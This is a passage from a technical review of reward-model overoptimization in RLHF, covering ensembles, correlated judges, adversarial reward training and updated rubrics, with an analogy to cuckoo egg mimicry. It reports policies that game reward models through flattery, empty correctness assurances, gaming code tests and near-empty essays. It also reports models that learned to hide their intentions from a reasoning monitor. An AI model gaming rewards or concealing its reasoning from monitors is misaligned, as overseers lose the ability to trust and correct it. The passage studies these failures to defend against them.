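Gao and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-3 models, with 6 billion parameters in the gold model and between 3 million and 3 billion in the proxies. They measured the amount of optimization by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. With the gold score set to zero at the start, the curves for best-of-$n$ and reinforcement learning were

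$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty. Roughly, $\alpha$ describes how fast the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ describes how fast the proxy's errors overtake the gains.

The best-of-$n$ curve is a parabola that peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where the gold score is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the peak score.) With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, for example, the gold score peaks at 1 when $d = 2$, a KL divergence of 4. The KL divergence for best-of-$n$ is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, so the peak comes at about $n = 147$. The gold score falls to 0.66 by $n = 60{,}000$ and returns to zero at about $n = 24$ million.

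The researchers chose the formula after seeing results up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-$n$, both to improve the answers and to make them worse, so KL is a poor scale for comparing the two. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difference with newer models. In its summarization and safety tests, best-of-$n$ came close to the highest reward possible at each KL divergence, while two reinforcement learning algorithms fell well short.

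Gao and colleagues also found that larger proxies led to higher gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance, and repeating the same comparisons four times didn't help, whereas collecting four times as many did. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their training settings.

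Random noise in the proxy can't explain why the gold score falls. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. On average, half of every extra point of proxy score is then real quality, so the proxy overstates the gains, but a higher score still means a better answer. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy will keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped improving the answers.

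The GPT-3 results are now mostly of historical interest, but the same design has since been used at larger scale. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and found that the peak gold score rose roughly linearly with $\sqrt{\ln M}$ as the number of comparisons, $M$, went from 600 to 300,000. This growth is slow, since 500 times as much data raises $\sqrt{\ln M}$ by only 40% over this range.

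The exact form is less certain, because for the smallest proxy a straight line in $\ln M$ explained 99.0% of the variation and the square root explained 99.2%. Larger datasets also had more prompts, with 300 comparisons for each prompt, so the smallest dataset covered just two. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a wider range of prompts.

Aouad and colleagues' theory suggests how far to optimize. The attainable gain grows with the square root of the KL budget until the budget reaches about the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons, and after that the data can't support further gains. This caps true quality but doesn't explain why quality falls when a developer optimizes further.

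### The first ensembles

If reward models make different mistakes, an answer that exploits one of them may not exploit the others. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using ensembles of five proxy reward models. All five started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same data, and they differed only in the random seeds that set the scoring layer's initial values and the order of the examples.

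The researchers combined the five members' scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty proportional to the variance. Suppose one answer scores 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7, and another scores 2.5 from every member. The first has the higher mean, 3 against 2.5. But its lowest score is 2, and with a penalty of half the variance its combined score is 1, so the lowest-score and variance-penalty rules both choose the second answer. An answer that all five members wrongly scored 7 would win under every rule.

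With best-of-12,500 selection, the ensembles reached final gold scores about 30% higher than single proxies did. Flipping a quarter of the labels, to imitate disagreement among human annotators, increased the advantage to about 75%. Using the ensemble mean still led to overoptimization on the noisy labels, but using the cautious rules did not. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it. A single proxy needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the final quality.

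Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested ensembles on human-annotated data and were less optimistic. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their seeds, and then fine-tuned each five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. (Since Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero, they also had to push each model's scores toward a common center before a median or minimum would mean anything.)

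On ordinary test data, the 25 reward models were about equally accurate. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs chose the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time on two of the three tasks. Ensembles of models from different pretraining runs worked better than ensembles from a single pretraining run, and both beat individual reward models.

Some failures persisted because every ensemble member made the same error. Summarizers became too brief when rewarded for factual accuracy and too wordy when rewarded for summary quality. Assistants overused stock answer formats. In one case, all the members gave a good score to a long reply that didn't answer the question. A gold-model experiment could easily miss such failures, because a gold model that also overrates long replies would score them as successes.

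Running five reward models takes more compute than running one. In 2024, Ramé and colleagues proposed averaging the models' weights instead of their scores, which leaves a single reward model to run. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that work on this method had used only reward models from the same pretraining run, which lack the more useful diversity that comes from separate pretraining runs.

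*UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) compares weight averaging and Coste and colleagues' three rules with a new method, which trains several specialized parts inside one reward model and then merges them. The stronger versions of this method generally reached higher gold scores than the other methods, but their scores still declined after a peak. The gold model learned from the same preference data as the proxies, so the test would not detect a bias that came from the data.

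Ensembles remain a standard baseline. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann et al., 2026) compares one with a method that needs only a single reward model. For each answer, the method calculates how much the reward model's last layer would have to change to switch training between encouraging and discouraging that answer. Answers that need only a small change get less weight. The method gave the best results in most of the paper's tests, but it can't catch a mistake that the reward model would still make after such a change.

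### What correlated judges are worth

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyze how much shared errors reduce the benefit of an ensemble. They call its members judges, because the analysis also covers language models prompted to score answers. They split each judge's score for an answer into three parts: the answer's true quality, a constant for the prompt, and an error $e_j$ that depends on the answer. The constant doesn't affect how answers to the same prompt rank, so only the error can make a worse answer win.

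Let $J$ judges have errors with variance $s^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$ between pairs. The variance of their mean error is the sum of $J$ variances and $J(J-1)$ covariances, divided by $J^2$:

$$v = \frac{J s^2 + J(J-1)\rho s^2}{J^2} = s^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

If the judges were independent, this would be $s^2/J$. The effective number of judges is the number of independent ones that would give the same variance:

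$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

When the errors of five judges have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, their average error has a variance of $0.6\,s^2$, the same as for 1.67 independent judges. Adding more judges can never raise this equivalent number above 2, as with egg cues at the same correlation.

The next step is to let a search exploit the errors. Out of $K$ candidate answers, the system picks the one with the highest mean score. The mean error of that answer can be no larger than the largest among all $K$. If the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the expected value of the largest is at most

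$$\frac{\ln K}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda v}{2}$$

for any positive $\lambda$. The value that makes this smallest is $\lambda = \sqrt{2\ln K / v}$, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{k \le K} \bar e_k\Big] \le \sqrt{2\,v \ln K}$$

Here $\bar e_k$ is the judges' mean error on candidate $k$. The bound grows slowly with the number of candidates, rising by 41% when that number goes from 32 to 1,024.

Since $v = s^2/J_{\text{eff}}$, an ensemble choosing among $K^{J_{\text{eff}}}$ candidates has the same bound as one judge choosing among $K$. The table uses $s = 1$ and starts from one judge and 32 candidates.

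| Judges | Correlation | Effective judges | Bound with 32 candidates | Candidates for the same bound as one judge with 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 1 | 2.63 | 32 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 1.18 | About 34 million |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.67 | 2.04 | About 320 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 1.98 | 1.87 | About 960 |

These are upper limits, and real errors can be much smaller. Afrin and Shihab simulated 120 combinations of $J$, $\rho$ and $K$ with normally distributed errors. In every combination, the chosen answer's score exceeded its true quality by an average of at most 56% of the bound. They also bound regret, which is how much worse the chosen answer is than the best candidate. That bound is twice as large, and simulated regret never exceeded 12% of it.

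Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a theorem that seems to contradict the limit of two effective judges. If a policy is optimal for the mean score of $n$ reward models, the gap between its true reward and the best achievable shrinks at a rate of $n^{-1/2}$. Quadrupling the number of reward models would halve the bound on this gap, and adding more would keep lowering the bound toward zero.

The difference comes from Monteiro Paes and colleagues' assumption that the reward models are independent draws from a distribution whose average equals the true reward for every answer, which rules out any shared error. If every model overrated flattery by one point, the mean would converge just as fast, but flattering answers would score one point above their true reward. The policy would then learn to flatter, however many reward models the developer averaged. Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave systematic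 bias to future work.

### Why disagreement can't reveal a shared error

A developer might hope to find the ensemble's mistakes by looking for answers on which the judges disagree. If the judges' constants for the prompt are the same, the expected variance among their scores is

$$s^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}\,(1-\rho)$$

For five judges with a correlation of 0.5, disagreement is $0.4\,s^2$ and the error that survives averaging is $0.6\,s^2$, which add up to the whole error variance. Disagreement therefore measures the part of the error that averaging removes. If the correlation rises to 0.9, disagreement falls to $0.08\,s^2$ even though the error in the mean rises to $0.92\,s^2$.

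Judges may agree because they are all accurate or because they share an error. Suppose that five judges all give flattering answers two extra points. People may really value flattery that much, or it may have no value and the judges share a two-point error. The scores are the same in both cases, so no calculation from them can tell the two apart. The developer needs an outside source of evidence, such as a program that checks answers or a person who knows the subject.

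If the anchor is noisy and the developer estimates each judge's error by subtracting the anchor's score, the anchor's mistakes enter every estimate and look like an error that all the judges share. Afrin and Shihab show that two anchors with independent mistakes solve this, because the developer can compare errors measured against one with errors measured against the other, and the anchors' noise cancels on average. Good pairs may be hard to find, though. When they compared two learned anchors from different model families, the anchors' scores had a correlation of 0.42 on math problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

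### Audits of real ensembles

In their first audit, Afrin and Shihab used four reward models from three families to choose among 32 answers, and measured errors against a separate reward model. The four were equivalent to about 1.5 independent reward models. When one small language model wrote the answers, overstatement fell from 1.19 with a single reward model to 0.80 with all four, while regret fell only from 1.80 to 1.62. When another wrote them, overstatement fell from 1.27 to 0.69 and regret from 1.72 to 1.45.

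The estimate of 1.5 may be too low, because the audit relied on a single learned anchor and can't separate errors the judges share from errors in the anchor. Afrin and Shihab's formula for anchor noise implies that four independent judges would appear equivalent to only 1.6 if the anchor were as noisy as each of them.

The uneven improvement is easier to explain. Much of an ensemble's effect is to make the chosen answer's score more accurate, while the answer itself gets only slightly better. Suppose true quality and each judge's error are normally distributed with a variance of 1. Replacing one judge with the average of five whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 cuts the overstatement of the chosen answer's quality by 33% but raises the quality itself by only 12%.

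For a second audit, Afrin and Shihab used grade-school math problems with known answers instead of learned anchors. They tried every combination of five judges, again with 32 candidates per problem. Compared with the average single judge, using all five together raised the share of problems with a correct chosen answer by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). It also reduced how much the scores overstated the quality of the chosen answers.

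No rule for combining the judges' scores was clearly better than the plain mean. Of 120 test problems, 44 had at least one correct candidate answer. The plain mean chose a correct answer for 12 of those 44. Three other rules, including taking the lowest score and weighting the judges by the covariance of their errors, chose correctly for 13, and the best single judge did so for 9. The test set was small and the model writing the answers was poor at math, so the experiment could easily have missed a useful difference between the rules.

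### Judges from different model families

Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) avoids noisy anchors by using questions with known labels. Nine language models from seven families labeled about 1,000 items. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the panel was equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. All nine models were right on 290 items and wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of items that all nine got wrong would have been less than one. In about half of the unanimous mistakes, the models reported a contradiction where there was none.

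Those 51 items matter more than the average correlation because a policy under optimization moves toward answers that every judge overrates, even if such answers are rare at the start. Two panels with the same average correlation can differ in how often all their members fail together.

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, let a policy search for such answers. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on grade-school math problems without using the correct solutions. The reward was the log probability that an evaluator gave to "Yes" when asked whether the answer was correct. At first, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly matching training with the true answers.

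With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The policy filled its solutions with empty assurances that the answer had to be correct, or repeated the final answer many times. Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the rewards from four evaluators of different families. This smoothed the reward curve, but accuracy still fell late in training as the reward rose. One of the evaluators was the policy itself, which changed during training, so the ensemble wasn't completely frozen.

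Averaging log probabilities is a fairly cautious way to combine evaluators. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 1 and the fourth gives it one in 10,000, the combined reward is the same as if all four had given it 10%. The policy still achieved a high reward, which required getting nearly all the evaluators to give "Yes" a high probability.

In runs with a single evaluator, it did help to include the correct answer in the evaluator's prompt for a small fraction of the problems. With 10% of problems, accuracy stayed stable, and with 1% it declined only slightly. One possible reason is that the logarithm gives confident rejections a very large penalty. Suppose that empty assurances raise the probability of "Yes" from 95% to 99% on most problems, but that an evaluator that can see the correct answer gives "Yes" a probability of one in 10,000. The gain is about 0.04 per problem and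 the loss is about 9, so showing the evaluator the answer to 1% of problems is enough to make the assurances lower the average reward.

### Correlated cues in hosts and ensembles

The effective number of judges has the same formula as the factor under the square root in the formula for combining egg cues. The Zambian warblers' egg traits were only weakly correlated, at about 0.1 to 0.2. Four equally informative cues with that correlation would be worth 2.5 to 3.1 independent ones. This is well above the 1.5 from Afrin and Shihab's four reward models, even if 1.5 is somewhat too low.

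This is probably because a bird's cues measure different things. An egg can have the right background color but the wrong spots. Reward models all read the same text and often learn from similar preferences, so adding a fifth to the ensemble is a bit like having the warbler check the color again. Running the code in an answer, or looking up the source it cites, is closer to checking the spots.

But even weakly correlated cues can fail together. If a cuckoo lineage evolves better color and better spots at the same time, both cues become less reliable, although neither trait predicts the other from egg to egg. Policy optimization can similarly move toward answers on which all the judges in an ensemble make larger errors than before. The developer's original estimate of the correlation then goes out of date, just as a cutoff would. Afrin and Shihab's bounds still hold when the search reacts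 to earlier scores, but only if the errors on each new answer stay within the assumed variance, which policy training does not guarantee.

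## Training experiments in which the reward model is updated

If a policy eventually finds the weak points of a frozen reward model, the natural response is to keep updating the reward model. People often call this an arms race. The term covers three procedures, which differ in where the new answers come from and who labels them.

| Procedure | Source of new answers | Source of new labels | Nearest host process |
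|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | A policy that searches for the reward model's mistakes | Usually an automatic rule | A bird that becomes stricter after meeting a planted egg |
| Iterated preference learning | The latest policy, between training runs | People, or a model that stands in for them | A warbler that refreshes its template each season |
| Continuous updating | The current policy, during training | Usually another language model | Hosts and cuckoos that evolve side by side |

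The biological matches are loose, especially for adversarial training. The robins became stricter because researchers planted eggs in their nests, and no wild host breeds parasites to improve its own defenses.

### Adversarial training

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) built a training loop that needs no human labels. It uses two reward models, one of which is the target of attack.

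1. Train an attacking policy to write answers that the target scores well and the other reward model scores very badly.
2. Keep the answers that beat the target's average score for the prompt and on which the two reward models disagree unusually strongly.
3. Pair each of these with an ordinary answer that the target scored above average, and label the ordinary answer as the better one.
4. Add about 1,000 such pairs to the original preference data, train a new reward model from scratch and attack that one.

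The attacker's reward is

$$r_{\text{target}}(x,y) - \lambda\, r_{\text{other}}(x,y)$$

as long as the target's score stays above its average for the prompt. The researchers tried values of $\lambda$ from 8 to 12, so the attacker gains far more by lowering the other model's score than by raising the target's.

Nobody checks the labels in step 3. They depend on the assumption that an answer is bad if the two models disagree about it this much. In a test with a gold reward model, this assumption held only for extreme cases. Disagreement correlated with the gold score at −0.70 among the attacker's answers and at −0.05 among ordinary ones. The loop also can't find a mistake that both reward models make, just as disagreement within an ensemble can't reveal a shared error.

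Bukharin and colleagues tried the attack on three leading public reward models with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters. Human judges agreed that the reward model had preferred the worse answer in 100%, 83% and 79% of the sampled cases, compared with 18% to 24% when the researchers trained a policy for too long against the same models. The successful answers had defects that any reader would notice, and each reward model had its own weaknesses. Attacks on one model rarely worked on another, partly because the attacker was rewarded for finding answers that a second model scored badly.

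After two rounds of retraining, the attack no longer succeeded. Ordinary RLHF with the retrained reward model kept improving the policy for two to three times as many steps as before. The policy's peak quality in the gold-model test was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was that its quality began to decline later. Adding more than about 1,000 attack pairs made the results worse, perhaps because the attacker's answers were too similar. The whole procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for conventional training.

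Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, leave the reward model as it is and train a detector to work alongside it. A policy called the Hacker looks for exploits, and a small classifier called the Auditor estimates the probability $A$ that an answer is genuinely good. The Auditor reads the reward model's activations, the internal numbers from which its last layer computes the score. Apart from a KL penalty, the Hacker's reward is

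$$r(x,y) + \lambda \ln A(x,y)$$

so it has to score well without being caught.

The Auditor's examples of good answers are ones that people preferred and that also passed a task-specific check. Its examples of exploits come from the Hacker, but some of the Hacker's answers score well because they are good, so the researchers selected only the suspicious ones. For each prompt, they took the direction in activation space from the rejected answer to the preferred one, and they treated a Hacker answer as suspicious if it outscored the preferred answer without moving in that direction. They also kept old exploits that the Auditor still missed and mixed them into later training to guard against the kind of forgetting that can cause cycles.

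In the second stage, they froze the Auditor and trained a new policy on a gated reward:

$$r(x,y)\,A(x,y)^{\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 2$, an answer keeps 81% of its score if the Auditor assigns it a 90% chance of being genuine, and 4% if the Auditor assigns it a 20% chance. The rule works only with positive scores, because shrinking a negative score toward zero would help the exploit. A developer may therefore have to rescale the scores first.

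These results are for a policy with 8 billion parameters. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and gaming means passing the visible tests without solving the programming problem.

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Gaming | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before RLHF) | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Ordinary RLHF | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
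| RLHF with a KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Ensemble average | 49.8% | 66.9 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| Method of Bukharin and colleagues | 47.6% | 72.8 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The Auditor removed most of the sycophancy that RLHF had added, with almost no loss of helpfulness. It removed less of the gaming, which was still nearly five times as common as before RLHF.

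The last two rows use the same Hacker, so their difference should show what the Auditor adds. Beigi and colleagues attribute the difference to retraining being a one-time fix that a policy can get around, while the Auditor checks every answer throughout training. That explanation is doubtful, because a retrained reward model also scores every answer, and the Auditor was frozen too. But the Auditor had trained for many rounds against a Hacker optimized to evade it, and it could use information in the activations that the final score discards. Among 1,000 answers with similarly high scores, it gave the genuine ones an average probability of 0.89 and the exploits 0.21. A fairer comparison would retrain the reward model as many times as the Auditor.

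### Iterated preference learning

Since the start of modern preference training, researchers have collected new judgments as the policy changes. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained agents on video games by asking people to compare short clips of play, and they kept asking as the agents improved. When they collected all the comparisons at the start instead, some agents learned strange behavior. In Pong, for example, an agent could learn to avoid losing points but not to score. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic applied the idea to a language-model assistant and updated its reward model and policy about once a week. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) says Bai and colleagues did this because the reward model was unreliable at high scores, where it had little data.

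Wolf and colleagues ran the first systematic study of overoptimization in this setting. In each round, the latest policy writes two answers to each of 1,000 prompts, a gold reward model labels the better one, a new proxy reward model learns from the labels, and reinforcement learning optimizes a policy against the proxy. They ran four rounds, mostly with eight random seeds, and varied three parts of the loop:

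- The preference data could be the newest comparisons only, a fixed-size sample from all rounds, or everything collected so far.
- The reward could come from the newest reward model alone or from a combination of all of them, such as their average or lowest score.
- The policy could restart from its original state, continue from the end of the last round, or start from a blend of earlier versions.

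Overoptimization shrank over the rounds. In round one, the gold score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence passed about 200. By round four, the score stayed positive at high divergence if the policy restarted from its original state, regardless of which data the reward model was trained on. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained after the fourth under every design.

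Pooling the data from all rounds worked best, partly because the pooled dataset was four times as large by round four. But reward models trained only on the newest comparisons also did much better than the first reward model, with no more data than it had, so judgments on new answers help even without a larger dataset. Combining old reward models did no better than using the newest one, except when the reward models were larger. Then, averaging them or taking the lowest score came close to pooling the data.

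Results depended heavily on the policy's starting point in each round. A policy that continued from the previous round overoptimized again in round two, and its average gold score did not exceed zero in rounds three and four, even though the reward model had been improving. Long optimization leaves a policy with little variety in its answers, so there are few better ones for training to reinforce. Blending gave steady improvement on average, but the worst runs did not recover. Restarting from the original policy was the most reliable option, although it discards anything useful the policy had learned. Hosts cannot similarly return cuckoos to an earlier stage of their evolution.

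The policy had only 410 million parameters and the proxy reward models 70 or 160 million, so the number of useful rounds may differ for current models. A more basic limitation is that the gold model both supplied every label and defined true quality, so no policy could fool the labeler.

### Continuous updating

In iterated preference learning, the reward model stays fixed for a whole training run. Continuous updating changes it every few steps, so an exploit has less time to spread. People can't label answers that quickly, so a language model usually labels them instead.

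In *Toward Evaluative Thinking*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) update the reward model by revising its rubric, a method they call Meta Policy Optimization. A language model grades essays against a written rubric. After every 10 batches of training, another language model reads the task, a sample of recent essays, their scores and the current rubric. It looks for essays that scored better than they should have, writes more detailed criteria and merges them into a new rubric. The grader uses the new rubric from then on, but its weights never change. One run produced 40 revisions, and most of the meaningful changes came in the first 5 to 10.

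GPT-4o judged head-to-head contests between the trained policies. With a 72-billion-parameter grader, the policy trained on the evolving rubric was rated 1,244 and the one trained on the same initial rubric left unchanged was rated 1,111, a gap that corresponds to winning about 68% of contests. The policy trained on a rubric written by experts was rated only 706, because it learned to submit almost empty essays that often still scored 4 or 5 out of 5. Two repeats failed in the same way, but they used the same random seed, so they add little evidence. Similar exploits appeared under the evolving rubric, and later revisions corrected them.

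The method did less well on summaries of legislation, where a fixed rubric that GPT-4o had helped refine beat the evolving one 1,149 to 1,079, although training with the evolving rubric produced summaries closer to those written by people. Kim and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o favored policies trained on rubrics it had helped write.

The clearest gains so far come from *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a system that can revise its scoring criteria, how each criterion is converted into points, and how the points are combined. Every five training steps, a language model diagnoses problems in recent answers and proposes several small changes to these rules. The system then rescores the same answers under the current rules and under each proposal. It adopts the proposal that best corrects the failure without disturbing scores that were already sound, or keeps the current rules if no proposal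 improves on them.

EvoRS raised the score of a policy with 4 billion parameters on a roleplay benchmark from 60.9 to 65.7. Four competing methods, two of which also updated their criteria, lowered it to between 58.6 and 60.0. On writing, EvoRS reached 57.0, against 56.5 for the best competitor. The researchers had also listed common exploits in advance and hidden the list from the model that revised the rules. These exploits appeared in 6.5% of the writing answers under EvoRS, down from 7.7% before training, while the competitors' rates rose to between 10.1% and 14.7%. With a larger policy, the roleplay gain from EvoRS was 1.8 points, compared with 4.8 for the smaller one.

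*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) adds penalties to an ordinary preference reward model. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent answers with their scores and may write one new penalty for a habit that the reward model seems to encourage. A smaller model checks every answer against the active penalties, and each match subtracts half a point. The system drops a penalty when the habit it targets disappears.

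In clinical counseling, training on the reward model alone raised an outside quality score to a peak of 3.69, but the score then fell to 3.37. With penalties, the score peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80. In creative writing, the final score was 60.5 with penalties and 54.8 without. In both tasks, quality still fell after its peak with penalties, but by less than without them.

The protection was specific to what the penalties covered. For example, without penalties, the share of counseling replies that began with the same word, a harmless habit, grew from almost none to about 60%. With penalties, the share grew in the same way until a penalty explicitly covered that word. The method also requires evidence of a habit from at least two of the 16 sampled prompts. If a habit occurs at random in 5% of answers, a single check has about a 47% chance of meeting that requirement. At 1%, the chance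 is about 4%, so a rare exploit can easily go undetected through several checks.

Researchers have also updated reward models while training video generators. *CoRe* (2026) reports that under a fixed reward model, a video generator's reward rose while image quality fell. The paper's method therefore keeps refitting the reward model to the generator's current output.

### Labels that reward an exploit

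All of these procedures assume that the new labels are better than the old reward model. Suppose the policy has learned to flatter, and each new comparison sets a flattering answer against a better, plainer one. Careful annotators choose the flattering answer 5% of the time. If a share $c$ of the labels comes from judges who always fall for flattery, the flattering answer wins with probability

$$q = 0.05\,(1-c) + c$$

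With enough data, a Bradley–Terry reward model will score the flattering answer higher than the plain one by

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

The flattering answer's reward minus the other answer's is −2.94 if no labels come from fooled judges, −1.77 if 10% do and −0.69 if 30% do. The difference becomes positive at about 47% and reaches 0.10 at 50%. With a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, even this small lead multiplies the odds of the flattering answer by 2.7. More labels from the same judges would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the bias.

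The next policy flatters more, annotators see more flattery, and the new reward model learns from their choices. The majority of annotators also has to be right for each kind of question. If annotators can spot flattery in answers about cooking but not medicine, the policy can learn to flatter only in answer to medical questions.

Even perfect judges may see too few useful comparisons. If a share $f$ of the policy's answers is flattering, a random pair has a $2f(1-f)$ chance of containing one flattering and one plain answer. This chance is 50% when half the answers flatter, 9.5% when 95% do and 2% when 99% do. The other pairs provide no information about whether flattery is good. The shortage of mixed pairs may be one reason pooling old and new data worked so well for Wolf and colleagues, though they did not test this explanation.

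Comparing new answers with older ones avoids the shortage, but the result then depends heavily on how the answers are labeled. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) trains its reward model on answers from before and after each policy update. If a developer assumed that the later answer was better, any exploit the policy had just learned would be labeled an improvement, and the reward model would learn to favor it.

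AI judges are not a safe substitute for human judges. When Bukharin and colleagues attacked the 70-billion-parameter reward model, human judges confirmed 83% of the attacks, but a 405-billion-parameter language model confirmed only 24%. The true gap may be smaller, because the AI judge had to choose the same answer whichever order the answers appeared in, and some of its verdicts may have been inconsistent. Still, a developer who relied on that judge would have missed most of the failures.

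The danger is greatest when the system generates its own training labels. *Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics* describes a system that builds its preference pairs entirely from the policy's output, with no human annotation. In their survey, Wang and colleagues cite experiments in which a model trained to judge using only self-generated signals often failed to become reliable. They conclude that such systems need human preferences or another outside check.

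A reward model is easiest to check independently when questions have known answers. *Evidence-Augmented Policy Optimization with Reward Co-Evolution for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) retrains its reward model only on judgments that agree with the final outcome. For open-ended questions, developers usually rely on human approval, often both to train the reward model and to test it. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that failures in training and testing will then be correlated. A reward model contaminated by mistaken approvals could pass its evaluation because the evaluators make the same mistakes.

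### Robustness to a new optimizer

A strong test of lasting robustness would freeze an updated reward model and train a different policy against it, preferably a larger one with more training. None of these studies does all of this. Bukharin and colleagues started both their attacker and their test policy from the same 8-billion-parameter model. In their restarted runs, Wolf and colleagues used each new reward model to train the same small policy with the same algorithm. Even then, the proxy's scores diverged from the gold model's again when the policy drifted far enough.

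There is better evidence on new kinds of exploit, but it is mixed. Beigi and colleagues trained an Auditor only on sycophancy, and it cut average answer length from 347 tokens to 178, close to the 162 reached with an Auditor trained on length. But it reduced gaming of code tests only from 61% to 48%, while an Auditor trained on that exploit reduced it to 20%.

In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) found less transfer. They tested eight reward models on 13 kinds of exploit and edited each model's last layer to make it less sensitive to the three or four kinds it handled worst. For those kinds, the share of pairs in which the reward model preferred the good answer rose from 62% to 86%, averaged over the eight models. (The paper's summary gives a gain of 21 points, but the individual results average 24.) For the other kinds, it rose only from 80% to 81%. Ordinary retraining on known exploits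 gave 70% for the targeted kinds and 82% for the others. The targeted kinds had more room to improve. The study did not train a policy against the edited models.

Two experiments trained a fresh policy with a repaired reward system, and neither had encouraging results. Baldo and colleagues retrained their reward model on the habits that their method had discovered, but reward hacking still occurred in the next run. Li and colleagues started a new run with the final scoring rules from EvoRS and kept them frozen. The roleplay score was 60.6, about 5 points below the full method and slightly below the untrained policy. The new policy may have found exploits that the rules didn't cover. Or the rules may have been too demanding for an untrained policy to learn from, in which case the low score wouldn't show that they were easy to exploit. We can't tell which explanation is right from the benchmark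 scores alone.

Updating the evaluator may also make a more capable policy's failures harder to see. Wang and colleagues describe experiments with a monitor that read a model's written reasoning and was good at catching exploits in programming tasks. When researchers added the monitor to the training signal, models learned to leave their intentions out of the reasoning and kept exploiting the tasks.

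## Long-term records from wild populations and production training

The experiments so far all ran under conditions that researchers chose, and most lasted days, weeks or a few rounds of training. Wild populations face changing weather, predators and parasite numbers for decades, and companies that update commercial models usually change several things at once. Records from these settings come closest to a real arms race, but more than one cause can often explain a trend.

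### Fifty years of prinia and cuckoo finch eggs

One of the few records that covers both host and parasite comes from southern Zambia, where cuckoo finches parasitize tawny-flanked prinias. In *Chase-away evolution maintains imperfect mimicry in a brood parasite–host system*, Dixit, Lund and colleagues (2023) measured photographs of 414 prinia eggs and 162 cuckoo finch eggs laid between 1970 and 2020. Prinia eggs have more complex patterns than cuckoo finch eggs, and prinias are more likely to reject an egg when its complexity differs greatly from that of their own. Selection should therefore favor complexity in both species, because it makes cuckoo finch eggs a better match and makes prinia eggs differ more from the parasite's. Biologists call the host's evolution away from the parasite "chase-away evolution".

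The measure of complexity combined six pattern traits, such as the number of markings and how much they vary in size. The researchers weighted the traits so that differences in complexity would best predict which eggs prinias reject today. Complexity had increased, with no significant difference in rate between the two species. The researchers then compared every cuckoo finch egg with every prinia egg from the same period. Mimetic fidelity was 4% higher in 2012–2020 than in 1970–2002, with a 95% interval from −3% to 12%. A classifier that used only complexity assigned 72% of the older eggs and 70% of the recent ones to the right species. Dixit and colleagues conclude that the hosts evolved away about as fast as the parasites approached.

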